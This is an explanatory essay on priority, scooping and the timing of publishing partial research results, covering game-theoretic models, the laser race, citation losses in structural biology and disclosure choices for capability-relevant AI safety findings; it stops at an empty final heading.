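# When to publish partial research results: priority and disclosure in science and AI labs

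## Partial results, priority and capability-relevant findings

Long research projects produce findings along the way. A team may work out the theory of a device before it builds one, or discover a flaw in software before it knows how far the flaw extends. The team then has to decide whether to publish what it has or keep working in private until it has more. Publishing earns credit and lets other people use the finding, but it also gives competitors the same starting point for the next step, and one of them may finish that step first.

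Sociologists, philosophers and economists have mostly studied how university researchers choose when to publish partial results. AI companies face a harder version of this choice, because some of their safety findings could also help someone build a more powerful system or do damage with an existing one.

### What makes a result partial

The philosopher Thomas Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, asked whether scientists should publish such findings, and began by defining them. He calls them intermediate results; "partial results" is a plainer name for the same thing. To count as a result at all, a piece of knowledge has to be large enough for a journal to accept it by current standards, which rules out a first successful calculation or a first batch of data. The result is intermediate if three conditions hold:

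1. The scientist who reaches it already intends to go on to a further result.
2. She expects the result in hand to help strongly with the further one.
3. It does in fact help strongly.

Here, an earlier result "helps" a later one if the later one would have taken more work without it. One could in principle count the extra work in hours.

Boyer's example of a project that fits is the French physicist Alain Aspect's work on entanglement, the quantum effect in which measurements on two distant particles are more strongly correlated than any purely local influence could explain. In 1976 Aspect published a detailed design for an experiment to test it. In 1981 and 1982 he and his colleagues published their measurements in several papers, first from a basic set-up and some months later from refined versions. Aspect's aim was clear because the design was published years before the measurements,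 and each paper prepared for the next.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, of 1905, does not fit the definition, even though the general theory of 1915 grew out of it. In 1905 Einstein thought he had a finished theory, and he realised only in 1907 that gravitation needed a new one. He had neither intended nor expected the later theory when he published the first, so he had no reason to wonder whether publishing would help someone else reach the next step before him. Boyer's definition depends on what the author has in mind because he wants to pick out the situations in which somebody actually faces a choice.

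For practical purposes, a partial result is a publishable finding that its author expects to build on soon. This definition relies on the author's intentions and expectations because no one can know until later whether the result helped as much as the author hoped. By this standard, a large share of what AI companies learn is probably partial, since a company that finds out something about its current model usually intends to use it on the next.

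### Priority and the duty to share

The priority rule is the convention that all the credit for a finding goes to whoever publishes it first, however close the race. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) quotes the French scientist François Arago, who held that "about the same time" proved nothing and that priority could depend on hours or even minutes. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) argues that the rule directs research effort efficiently when a second success at the same task would add little benefit to society.

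Scientists also recognise a duty to share. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton called this norm "communism", in the sense of common ownership. He argued that findings belong to the community because they come out of collaboration. The discoverer can claim recognition and esteem, but no special right to use or control them. Merton thought this explained why scientists fight so bitterly over who was first, because recognition is the only property they have. It also explained their mixed feelings about someone like Henry Cavendish, who made important discoveries and did not communicate them. Colleagues might admire his modesty, but by the standards of science it was misplaced, because secrecy violates the norm even when the secretive person has nothing to gain by it. Later surveys that Heesen cites found that more than 90% of scientists recognise the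 duty to share, and that most, though fewer than 90%, consistently act on it.

Once a project is finished, a scientist's self-interest and her duty to share are both reasons to publish, since she has no further use for the finding and can get credit for it only by publishing. If she publishes a partial result, she gets credit for that step but also helps her rivals reach the next one, and the priority rule rewards whoever gets there first. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, therefore describes the rule as a "powerful disincentive" to share information before a research programme reaches its goal. In his view, every scientist would be better off if all of them shared, but each does better by withholding results, so they need something like a social contract to make sharing happen.

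Heesen disagrees, arguing that even a purely selfish researcher would publish. Scientists can claim credit for a partial result as well as for the final one, and he thinks this credit is often worth more than the lead they give up. Whether publishing is in a researcher's interest depends on how credit and difficulty are spread over the steps of a project, and researchers can use formal models to work this out case by case.

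### How often somebody else gets there first

Holding back a partial result risks losing priority when a scientist has competitors, and Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave reasons to think that most scientists do. He wrote that the history of science records thousands of cases in which people independently made similar discoveries, sometimes almost simultaneously and sometimes years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Merton went further, proposing in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception" and need the special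 explanation.

He also noticed that the fear of losing a race makes some people secretive in the early stages of their work and leads others to publish prematurely to establish a claim. The choice is hard mostly because a close rival is a reason both to publish now and to reveal nothing.

But long lists of multiple discoveries show only that they happen, not how often, because the compilers didn't count discoveries that had a single discoverer. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, makes this point and reviews later attempts to measure the rate. An early one is the survey behind *Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974), which covered American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. More than 60% said that another scientist had beaten them to publication, or "scooped" them, at least once in their careers, and about a third were worried that it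 would happen to their current work. Only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%, assuming the average respondent was halfway through.

The two figures are compatible because a small risk on each project adds up over a career. A researcher who runs a 2.5% risk on each of forty projects has a chance of nearly two in three of being scooped at least once. Scientists seem to overestimate the risk. Structural biologists put their chance of being scooped at 27% when the real figure was 3%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine. Patent disputes suggest an even lower rate. Clancy compares 1,329 American rulings on who invented something first with 6.3 million successful patent applications, a rate of about 0.02%.

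Averages of this kind mix important ideas with forgettable ones, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can tell in advance will be big. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, come closer to Merton's view. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older paper, meaning that later work cited the new papers in its place, and found that breakthroughs typically arrive in groups. This test is loose, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without reporting the same result, and so may not have competed for credit. Merton had modelled multiple discoveries as independent chance events with a steady average rate, but Li and colleagues found a long tail, in which a few openings attract a great many discoverers. A researcher on a crowded problem widely known to be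 important should therefore expect a risk higher than 2.5%.

### Safety research and capability-relevant findings

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, or to find out where they do not. It includes testing whether a model will help with an attack, checking for signs that it deceives its users, and designing training methods that make such behaviour less likely. Interpretability is the study of how a trained model works inside and why it gives the outputs it does. It is needed because a language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, and nobody, including its developers, can simply read off from those numbers why the model answered as it did.

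An AI company can disclose a finding in a research paper, a blog post, a system card or a private briefing. A paper usually gives enough detail for others to repeat the work, and its date settles priority. A post on the company's own blog is quicker and can include as much of the method as the company likes. A system card, which a company issues with a new model, describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what risks came up. It often reports a safety result without the full method. The company can also brief outsiders privately, such as a government agency, an independent evaluator or another firm with the same problem. A private briefing may do a lot of good, but it earns no priority in the ordinary sense, because the scientific community never learns who knew what.

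A finding is capability-relevant if it could help someone build a more capable model or do harm with one, whatever its author intended. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work, because they wanted a way to train AI systems towards goals that are hard to write down. The technique also made language models far better at following instructions and became a standard part of building commercial chatbots, so it belongs to both safety research and product development.

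Findings can be more or less capability-relevant, and authors have to judge how much before they publish. Almost any real insight into how models work might help someone improve them, so authors cannot decide whether to publish a finding only by asking if it is capability-relevant.

### Three reasons for holding a finding back

People may withhold a finding to protect a lead, to prevent harm, or to finish checking it. These reasons are easy to confuse because the outward behaviour is the same, but they differ in whom the researcher could safely tell and in what would lead them to disclose the finding.

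A researcher who withholds a result to protect her lead can still share it with anyone who is not a competitor. Her reason for waiting ends when she completes the next step or a rival publishes the same finding. If she is worried about harm, completing the next step doesn't remove the reason to wait, but a repair or some other defence can, and a competitor whose product has the same flaw may be among the first who should hear of it. If she is unsure the result is right, she needs other experts, possibly including her rivals, to check it, and she can publish once it holds up. Waiting for such checks hardly conflicts with the duty to share, since the goal of science, as Merton put it, is to extend certified knowledge.

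The standard term for the worry about harm is "information hazard", which comes from *Information Hazards* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also be just an idea, because a well-prepared group that learns something is possible may be able to work out the details. Even facts that are already public can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them. Bostrom observes that the better defenders are at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker, which is a problem for safety researchers. He adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

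The protection gained by withholding a dangerous finding depends on how soon someone else would discover it. Clancy calculates that if the chance of another person publishing an idea is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. In that case, withholding the finding could delay the harm for a long time. But he warns that the rate may not stay constant and that ideas differ greatly in importance. The findings that seem most worth withholding are also likely to be ones that several groups are already pursuing. Withholding those may delay the harm by only months, though that can still be enough time to repair a flaw.

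Bostrom uses "information hazard" broadly enough to cover losing a lead as well as causing harm. He includes a "competitiveness hazard", the risk that a competitor will learn something and weaken our position, and treats a firm's loss of its intellectual property as a special case. A company could therefore call a finding an information hazard and mean only that its rivals would profit from it. Commercial and safety motives for withholding capability-relevant findings often coincide, since a method that makes models stronger is worth money to the company that keeps it and may be dangerous in the hands of others. Outsiders trying to tell which motive explains a company's decision to withhold a finding can ask whether it has told the people who could act on the danger, and what would lead it to publish.

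## The laser, 1958–1960: when it pays to publish a first step

Different people were first to design a laser and first to build a working one. A laser produces an intense, narrow beam by making excited atoms release their light in unison. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had done the same with microwaves in 1954, using a device called the maser. In September 1957 he realised that visible light might be no harder to work with than microwaves, and he began working out the details with his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow, of AT&T's research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories.

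"Infrared and Optical Masers" showed that a laser would need only a practical amount of power. It also proposed a long, narrow chamber with mirrors at both ends and transparent sides, so that only light travelling along the axis would build up. Other American scientists had already had some of these ideas, as Bromberg notes in *The Birth of the Laser* (1988), but the paper combined them and supported them with calculations. AT&T filed a patent application, and *Physical Review* received the paper in August 1958 and published it that December.

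The design was a partial result in Boyer's sense, because Townes and Schawlow were already planning to build the device. In July 1958 Townes asked the Air Force for money to build a potassium-vapour laser, and Schawlow started on solid materials at Bell Labs. They could have kept the design to themselves while they worked.

### The race that followed

The paper drew competitors into laser research. William Smith, who ran a microwave group at IBM, moved the group to lasers after the paper appeared, and two of its members had two kinds of laser working by December 1960. Anthony DeMaria, a young engineer at United Aircraft, took up lasers because the paper had captivated him. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser, who all worked on lasers at Bell Labs in 1960, recall in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* (2010) that the paper greatly stimulated other laboratories.

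One competitor, Gordon Gould, didn't need the paper because he already had his own design. He was a graduate student at Columbia in October 1957, when Townes asked him about a lamp for exciting thallium vapour. The question alarmed Gould, who had been thinking about lasers himself, and by 13 November he had written his design in a notebook and had it notarised. Schawlow and Townes didn't know about it, according to a history published by Optica, a society for optics researchers. Gould took the idea to TRG, a small defence contractor, which asked the Pentagon's research agency for 300,000 dollars and received 999,000 for a secret programme to build lasers.

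Gould also applied for a patent, but lost to Schawlow and Townes. Neither side claimed to have built anything, so each relied on its filing date. *Gould v. Schawlow* (OpenJurist) gives those dates as 30 July 1958 for Schawlow and Townes and 6 April 1959 for Gould, though Boyer puts Gould's filing in March. Gould kept litigating. History of Information's *The Complicated Discovery of the LASER* reports that in 1987 a federal judge ordered the Patent Office to give him patents on two important types of laser. Schawlow and Townes had received the scientific credit long before then.

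Bell Labs fully expected to build the first laser, according to Physics World's *And then there was light*. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories in California built it instead, and his ruby laser first worked on 16 May 1960. He had worked intensively on the project after a conference Townes organised in September 1959, where he learned that the leading groups were in trouble. At Columbia, potassium vapour was darkening the glass and attacking the seals. Schawlow told the conference that pink ruby wouldn't work. Maiman mistrusted the supporting measurement, an estimate that ruby used only about 1% of the light it absorbed, and built his laser with pink ruby.

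Boyer concludes that publishing the design "certainly" stopped Schawlow and Townes from building the first laser, but Bromberg's history doesn't support that much confidence. Schawlow and Townes's potassium device was stuck for reasons unrelated to competitors, TRG had money and its own design, and Maiman won with a material that Schawlow had ruled out. Publishing may well have hurt their chances, but secrecy would hardly have ensured that they built the first laser.

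If Schawlow and Townes had claimed nothing until they could demonstrate a laser, they might also have lost the patent. Gould filed a little over eight months after they did, and nobody had a working laser until more than twenty-one months after their filing, so his application would very probably have come first. This is a strong argument for filing early, but not quite one for publishing early, because the patent depended on the July filing and they could in principle have kept the paper back. The paper earned them recognition from other physicists. Townes shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for the principle behind masers and lasers. The prize also covered his maser work, so one can't say how much the 1958 paper contributed, but the people who supplied the principle did at least as well out of the laser as the man who built the first one.

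Maiman published a partial result of his own in June 1960, in a paper showing that ruby fluoresces much more efficiently than people had believed. He then worried that it would lead others to the ruby laser, and his managers were afraid that Columbia would scoop them. He rushed a short report on the laser itself to *Physical Review Letters*, which rejected it. According to Tau Beta Pi, an engineering honour society, an editor thought it looked like an extension of the June paper. Nelson and colleagues attribute the rejection partly to the journal's opposition to publishing work in instalments. Maiman had to send a shorter version to *Nature*, and Hughes held a press conference in July. When Bell Labs reproduced his result and described it in detail in *Physical Review Letters*, some readers at first concluded that Bell Labs had built the first laser.

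So Maiman's first paper harmed him even though no competitor used it to beat him. Boyer mentions in a footnote that leading journals may refuse a result if one of its steps is already in print, but neither his model nor the later ones include this risk.

### Boyer's two scientists

Boyer's model reduces the situation to two equally able scientists working through the same chain of steps. In each interval, each scientist has a probability *p* of completing her next step. She can then publish it, which earns her a reward *v* but lets her rival start on the following step too, or she can say nothing and carry on alone. If both publish the same step in the same interval, they split the reward. Boyer deliberately exaggerates the disadvantage of publishing. In the model the rival catches up completely, whereas in reality an author usually keeps some know-how that never gets into the paper.

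Even so, if all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a scientist does better by publishing each one as soon as it is done than by saving everything for the end. Boyer proves this for a project with a definite last step and for a contest with a deadline, such as a job application. He compares only plans that scientists fix in advance, so the proofs don't cover someone who decides whether to publish each step based on how the race is going.

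The answer can change if the steps are unequal. Take a project with two equally hard steps, worth *v*₁ and *v*₂. Boyer shows that a scientist should hold back the first step if

$$v_2 > \frac{2-p}{1-p}\,v_1.$$

When research is hard, so that *p* is small, hiding the first step is better than publishing it only if the second step is worth more than about twice as much as the first. A scientist who has just finished step one and publishes it gets *v*₁ for certain and has an even chance of *v*₂, so publishing is worth *v*₁ + ½*v*₂. If she hides it, she has about an even chance of finishing step two before her rival finishes step one, in which case she gets both rewards. Otherwise he publishes step one and they race for *v*₂ on equal terms. Hiding is therefore worth about ½*v*₁ + ¾*v*₂, which is more than publishing is worth when *v*₂ is more than twice *v*₁.

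The same threshold applies to difficulty. If the rewards are equal, researchers benefit from hiding the first step once the second is more than about twice as easy. Boyer is less worried about this case because an easy second step will soon end the secrecy. If the second step is just as hard as the first but brings a much larger reward, the first finding can stay secret for as long as the second step takes.

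### The Intermediate Results Game

Boyer admits that two equal scientists are a narrow basis for conclusions about science. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy developed a more general model in *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016), a computer science paper first presented in shorter form in 2014. In their model, any number of researchers of differing ability compete over a project with many parts. They proved that if the rewards are roughly proportional to difficulty, immediate publication by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Heesen independently developed essentially the same game, strengthened the result and used it to explain why scientists share.

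He calls it the Intermediate Results Game. A project has stages that scientists must complete in order, and each stage *j* carries a credit *c*ⱼ. Scientist *i* works on stage *j* at speed λᵢⱼ, so she takes 1/λᵢⱼ units of time on average to finish it. The actual times are random and exponentially distributed, so her chance of finishing a stage in the next hour doesn't depend on how long she has already worked on it. When several people are working, each one's chance of finishing first is her speed divided by the sum of everyone's speeds.

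When a scientist finishes a stage, she either publishes it or hides it. If she publishes, she gets the credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, and everyone else can move on to the next stage. If she hides it, she starts on the next stage while the others are still catching up. Whoever finishes the last stage publishes everything she has, and the game ends.

Heesen's condition for sharing is that earlier stages earn at least as much credit as later ones, relative to their difficulty. He calls it Proportional Credit. In symbols, for every scientist *i* and every earlier stage *j* and later stage *j′*,

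$$c_j\lambda_{ij} \ge c_{j'}\lambda_{ij'}.$$

Credit multiplied by speed is the rate at which a scientist can expect to earn credit while she works on a stage. The condition is therefore that this rate never rises as the project advances.

One of Heesen's examples doesn't meet the condition and can be worked by hand. Two scientists, Ada and Ben, each have speed 1 on stage one and speed 3 on stage two, so the second stage is three times as easy. Each stage earns 16 credits. Neither scientist can tell whether the other is hiding something.

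Suppose that Ben publishes whatever he finishes. If Ada does too, they are in identical positions and each can expect half of the 32 credits, which is 16. If Ada hides stage one, her prospects depend on who finishes it first:

- Half the time Ben does. He publishes, they race for stage two on equal terms, and the race is worth 8 to Ada.
- Half the time Ada does. She is then working at speed 3 while Ben is still on stage one at speed 1, so she has a ¾ chance of finishing the whole project before he publishes anything, and then she gets all 32. In the remaining quarter of cases Ben publishes stage one and draws level, and her even chance at stage two is worth 8. Altogether this gives ¾ × 32 + ¼ × 8 = 26.

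If Ben publishes, hiding is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 26 = 17 to Ada, and publishing is worth 16. If Ben hides, hiding is worth 16 to her and publishing is worth 15. Ada does better by hiding whatever Ben does, and the same is true of him, so both hide.

If some of the credit moves to the harder stage, so that stage one is worth 24 and stage two is worth 8, the total is still 32 and the credit is exactly proportional to difficulty. If Ben finishes stage one first, Ada's even chance at stage two is worth only 4. If she finishes it first and hides her result, she can expect ¾ × 32 + ¼ × 4 = 25. Hiding is now worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 25 = 14.5, while publishing is still worth 16. Ada still gets all 32 if she completes both stages before Ben completes stage one, but she loses more than before if he completes it while she is hiding her result.

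| Ada's expected credit | Ben publishes | Ben hides |
|---|---|---|
| Credits 16 and 16: Ada publishes | 16 | 15 |
| Credits 16 and 16: Ada hides | 17 | 16 |
| Credits 24 and 8: Ada publishes | 16 | 17.5 |
| Credits 24 and 8: Ada hides | 14.5 | 16 |

Ada and Ben do not need exact proportionality. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen 2017), a companion paper with the proofs, gives the exact threshold for two scientists and two stages. Ada's rate of earning credit on stage one, divided by her rate on stage two, must be at least Ben's share of their combined speed on stage two. If the two are equally fast, that share is one half, which agrees with Boyer's factor of two. In the example, the break-even point is 19.2 credits for stage one and 12.8 for stage two.

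### What the theorems prove

Heesen proves that if Proportional Credit holds, immediate publication by everyone is the only equilibrium, for any number of scientists and stages. Uniqueness is his main addition to the earlier result. It rules out a second equilibrium in which everyone hides their results and nobody would gain by being the first to publish. He also proves that a scientist who alone departs from immediate publication is strictly worse off. In a version where scientists know when a rival has finished something in secret, there can be other equilibria, but they differ only in what scientists would do in situations that never arise.

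This works because the total credit is fixed, so whatever one scientist gains, the others lose. When one scientist hides a stage, the project takes longer because the others have to redo it. A colleague who publishes everything keeps gaining credit during the extra time. Under Proportional Credit, she gains it at least as fast on the early stage, where the secret has kept her, as she would later on. She therefore ends up with more than if everyone had shared, so the lone hider ends up with less. In the 16–16 example, the extra time helps Ben much less, because he spends it on a stage that yields a third as much credit per hour as the one Ada has moved on to.

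Real scientists don't decide whether to publish by solving a game, so Heesen also considers people who mostly repeat what they did last time, occasionally try something else, and keep the change if it earned them more credit. If the experiments are rare enough, such people eventually learn to publish and nearly always go on doing so. This makes the result a more believable account of how sharing could have become normal, though it still assumes that people play the same kind of game many times and can see how much credit each attempt brought.

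The fastest scientist has the most to gain from secrecy. Suppose the two stages of a project earn equal credit and everyone completes the second 50% faster than the first. Heesen calculates that the faster of two scientists then has a reason to hide her first-stage result only if she is at least twice as fast as her rival. By this logic, Schawlow and Townes, the favourites in the laser race, had the best case for keeping quiet.

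Secrecy is less attractive when there are more rivals at the start, because one of them will probably catch up soon. For a chain of steps, Banerjee and colleagues show that publishing an earlier step is the better choice if its reward, relative to its difficulty, is at least a certain fraction of the later step's. That fraction is the best researcher's share of everyone's combined ability, so with ten equal researchers it is one tenth. In one of their examples, two equal researchers face a first step that is half as hard as the second, and publishing it is better as long as the second step's reward is less than four times the first's.

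They also show that if all the credit goes to the last step, everyone keeps their intermediate results secret, and on a long project the resulting delay grows in proportion to the number of researchers. For example, if ten equal teams face a hundred steps that would each take one team a month on average, they can expect to finish in ten months by sharing everything. If none of them shares, even the luckiest team will probably need about seven years.

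### Strevens's social contract and Heesen's reply

Strevens's case for a social contract concerns the time before a discovery, when the interests of the scientist and of society, in words that Heesen quotes, "appear to be diametrically opposed". Strevens describes a situation in which everyone would gain from sharing but each does better by withholding, which Heesen calls a prisoner's dilemma. *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* uses mathematical models of discovery to argue that universal sharing can be fair and advantageous to all the competing teams, so that all of them would be willing to agree to it. The teams would still need a way to enforce the agreement. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma remains popular. *Prisoner's science* (2023), an essay on biomedical research, applies it to establishing priority.

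Heesen's theorems show that no contract is needed where credit is proportional. In his 16–16 example, credit isn't proportional, and Ada and Ben both hide. This isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 16 credits whether both hide or both publish, so neither would gain from a contract. The example therefore gives Strevens less support than their hiding might suggest. Hiding does hurt the people waiting for the result, because the project takes 0.79 units of time on average instead of 0.67.

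In Strevens's model, scientists have a shared interest in cooperating because a project can fail, with nobody ever reaching the goal. Sharing improves everyone's chances and so increases the total credit available. Heesen accepts that this model is more realistic in one respect, since research projects do sometimes fail.

A scientist who finishes one project starts another, so it may make more sense for her to care about credit per unit of time than about credit per project. Heesen proves that his theorems still hold on that measure. In the 16–16 example, a contract would do Ada and Ben no good if only total credit counted. Counting speed as well gives them a shared interest in publishing. Over a long run of such projects, Ada would earn about 24 credits per unit of time if both published and 20.2 if both hid. They don't need a contract to get the better result, because each does better by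 publishing whatever the other does. If Ada alone hid, the projects would take longer and she would earn only 23.3. If Ben hid, she would still do slightly better by publishing.

A more awkward fact for Heesen is that scientists not only share but expect each other to. In his game, a scientist's secrecy helps her rivals, so they should encourage it. He answers that the expectation comes from scientists working on neighbouring problems, who need the result but aren't in the race. If sharing is a contract between rivals, as Strevens thinks, rivals should complain loudest when someone breaks it, whereas on Heesen's account the neighbours should. Heesen reports no data on this, and the two groups may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a neighbour can become a rival as soon as the result comes out.

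### How well the assumptions hold

Both Boyer and Heesen assume that somebody always finishes the project. If the last step may never come, the total credit is no longer fixed, and Heesen leaves open whether his results would still hold. For the individual, the risk of failure is probably another reason to publish, because someone who holds back a first step may give up certain credit for it and never complete the second. Schawlow and Townes used potassium vapour as the worked example in their paper, but no potassium vapour laser was running by the end of 1960.

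The models also assume a fixed number of competitors, which is wrong for the laser because the paper itself drew people in. Such newcomers make publishing less attractive, since they weren't working on the first step and couldn't have caught up with someone who kept it secret. Suppose publishing stage one brings three more scientists, each as fast as Ada and Ben, into the race for stage two. Stage one then has to earn 2.4 times as much credit as stage two before Ada prefers to publish, compared with 1.5 times without the newcomers. As more newcomers join, this ratio rises towards 3, the ratio Proportional Credit requires in this example, but never exceeds it. Under proportional credit, publishing therefore remains worthwhile for Ada however many people her paper attracts.

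Publication can also drive people out of a race. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who choose whether to enter a race, since joining costs money and takes them away from other work. In one example, three scientists consider a problem worth 20 units, with an entry cost of 4. The strongest can profitably compete with either of the others, but the weakest would lose about 0.8 on average by joining the other two. If scientists can publish partial results, some may leave after the easy stages, even though they would have stayed to the end if only the complete solution counted. The final step may then take longer than under secrecy. This doesn't seem to have happened with the laser, where the first step showed people that a valuable second one was within reach.

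The steps don't have to come in a fixed order. Heesen, like Banerjee and colleagues, extends his results to projects in which several steps are open at once, but under stricter conditions. Earlier steps can no longer earn less than their proportional share, and Heesen must also assume that sharing is the quickest way to finish, which isn't always true. In his example, two scientists face two independent steps, and each is twice as fast at a different step. They would finish soonest by dividing the work, in 7/12 of a unit of time on average. But if one step earns more than twice as much as the other, both will start on that one, and they will need 2/3. Banerjee and colleagues find this kind of herding throughout their model when everyone publishes. The laser teams instead tried gases, rubies and other crystals in parallel, and the winner had picked a material that the best-known expert had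 dismissed. The models can't capture this because they assume that all researchers know in advance which steps lead to the goal.

Strevens's sharpest objection is that, for material that never becomes a paper, such as raw data, failed attempts and details of method, "nothing will be shared until something relevant is ready for publication". Heesen answers that scientists share much less of this material, so Strevens may be explaining a norm that doesn't exist. That seems right, but it concedes a lot, because an unpublished detail can be what a rival most needs. Heesen's remedy is to give credit for smaller contributions. Boyer had already noticed that, by his own theorems, scientists should publish half-steps if a new journal accepted them. He thinks the work of writing, reviewing and finding so many papers limits how small a publishable step can be. He also suspects that scientists on a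 long project will combine steps too small to be worth publishing alone with the next one, until the bundles are roughly equal, and will publish each bundle as soon as it is complete.

The assumption most likely to fail is Proportional Credit. Heesen concedes that science tends to reward results for their social value, which needn't match their difficulty, and that whoever completes the last step may get a disproportionate share of the credit. Where that happens, his game predicts secrecy, and he suggests that this may explain why scientists sometimes withhold results. The laser was a favourable case for publishing early, because physicists gave so much credit for the principle. The case is much weaker for a company that earns nearly all its money from the finished product.

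Boyer, Heesen, and Banerjee and colleagues all recommend giving more credit for early steps. Banerjee and colleagues point to the Polymath project, in which mathematicians work together on open problems publicly online. The project published its first results under a collective pseudonym and later began to list who had contributed what. Banerjee and colleagues advise breaking a large project into many small parts and giving credit for each in proportion to its difficulty. Somebody then has to judge that difficulty, which is easy in a model where everyone knows the speeds but much harder after a result is published, when it may look obvious.

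## Protein structures: what being scooped costs

In Boyer's and Heesen's models, whoever publishes a step first gets all the credit for it. Real scientists who come second often publish anyway, so they presumably still get some credit. How much they lose is hard to measure, because a beaten team may drop its project without leaving any record, and two papers on one topic may not answer the same question. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) avoided both problems by studying structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

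### How a database records a race

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Researchers find about nine in ten of these shapes by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern of spots. This can take years. There is one right answer, so two teams that solve the same protein have made nearly the same discovery.

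Journals require a team to upload its structure to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of more than 150,000 structures, before they publish the paper. The PDB records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure confidential, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the PDB releases the structure anyway after a year. Hill and Stein could therefore see projects that never became papers. They counted a team as scooped if a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein came out between the team's deposit and the release of its structure.

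In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, worked on the same pair of joined proteins. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine did, but Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The PDB released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*, where the Leiden team remarked that the two results were essentially identical. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's 39.

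Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In each race, both teams had finished their structures without seeing the other's, so without the winners, the losers would probably have been first. The winning teams differed somewhat from the losing ones. For example, they came somewhat more often from top-50 universities and less often from Asia. But the two teams' structures were almost equal in technical quality, and adjusting for differences between the teams only lowered the estimated loss of citations from just under 25% to 21%.

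### What the losers lost

Scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to become papers than winning projects, 88% of which did. They were also about 6 points less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, where 32% of the winners appeared. Over five years they received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of each pair's total.

Most of that loss comes from where the scooped paper is published. When both teams published in ranked journals, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Editors and reviewers apparently care much more than readers about who was first. *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* occasionally print scooped papers, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out, and the journals had already accepted more than half.

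Longer delays also went with larger citation losses. Projects released within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those released about eight months later lost half. Teams have some control over how long they take, and those with weaker papers may take longer, so these figures don't show how many citations each month of delay loses. They do suggest that a near-tie does little harm.

Reputation can matter more than priority. When two labs of similar standing raced, the one that published first received about 55% of the citations. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65%, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

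In the five years after being scooped, scientists were 2% less likely than winners to publish anything in the life sciences and 6% less likely to publish a PDB structure. Their later work, excluding the paper from the race, received 20% fewer citations. The loss was 34% for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for more experienced ones. Part of this is probably due to people who stopped publishing altogether, since those who continued published about as many papers as the winners. The effects were smaller and less certain after ten years.

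All these teams had finished their work. Hill and Stein also looked at 1,778 cases in which a team had its X-ray data, but no deposited structure, when a rival's came out. Teams that carried on took about 1.4 years longer than those scooped after depositing. They tended to add more structures to the paper and to write more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, which the winner had just supplied. This supports the assumption in the models that publishing a step helps competitors with their own work. Despite the extra effort, these teams' papers received 28% fewer citations than the winners'.

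### What scientists expected to lose

In September 2019 Hill and Stein emailed 8,984 structural biologists and asked them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, only to be scooped by a paper in *Science*. On average, the 822 who replied predicted that if the rival's paper received 100 citations, theirs would receive 41, or 59% fewer.

The question described an outstanding project beaten early in the publication process, so an average over all races isn't quite the right comparison. Hill and Stein therefore also picked out races in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the other was scooped soon after its deposit.

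| | All projects or races | Most comparable | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loss of citations | 21% | 14% | 59% |
| Fall in journal rank (standard deviations) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The scientists were too pessimistic on every measure, though they were right that a top project can fall far in journal rank. Some of the gap may arise because Hill and Stein count only rival structures of nearly the same protein, whereas a biologist might feel scooped by any paper that reveals the interesting part of her finding. People who worry about being scooped may also have been more likely to answer the survey. But scientists decide when to publish based on what they expect, so an exaggerated fear can affect their work as much as a justified one.

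### Faster and worse

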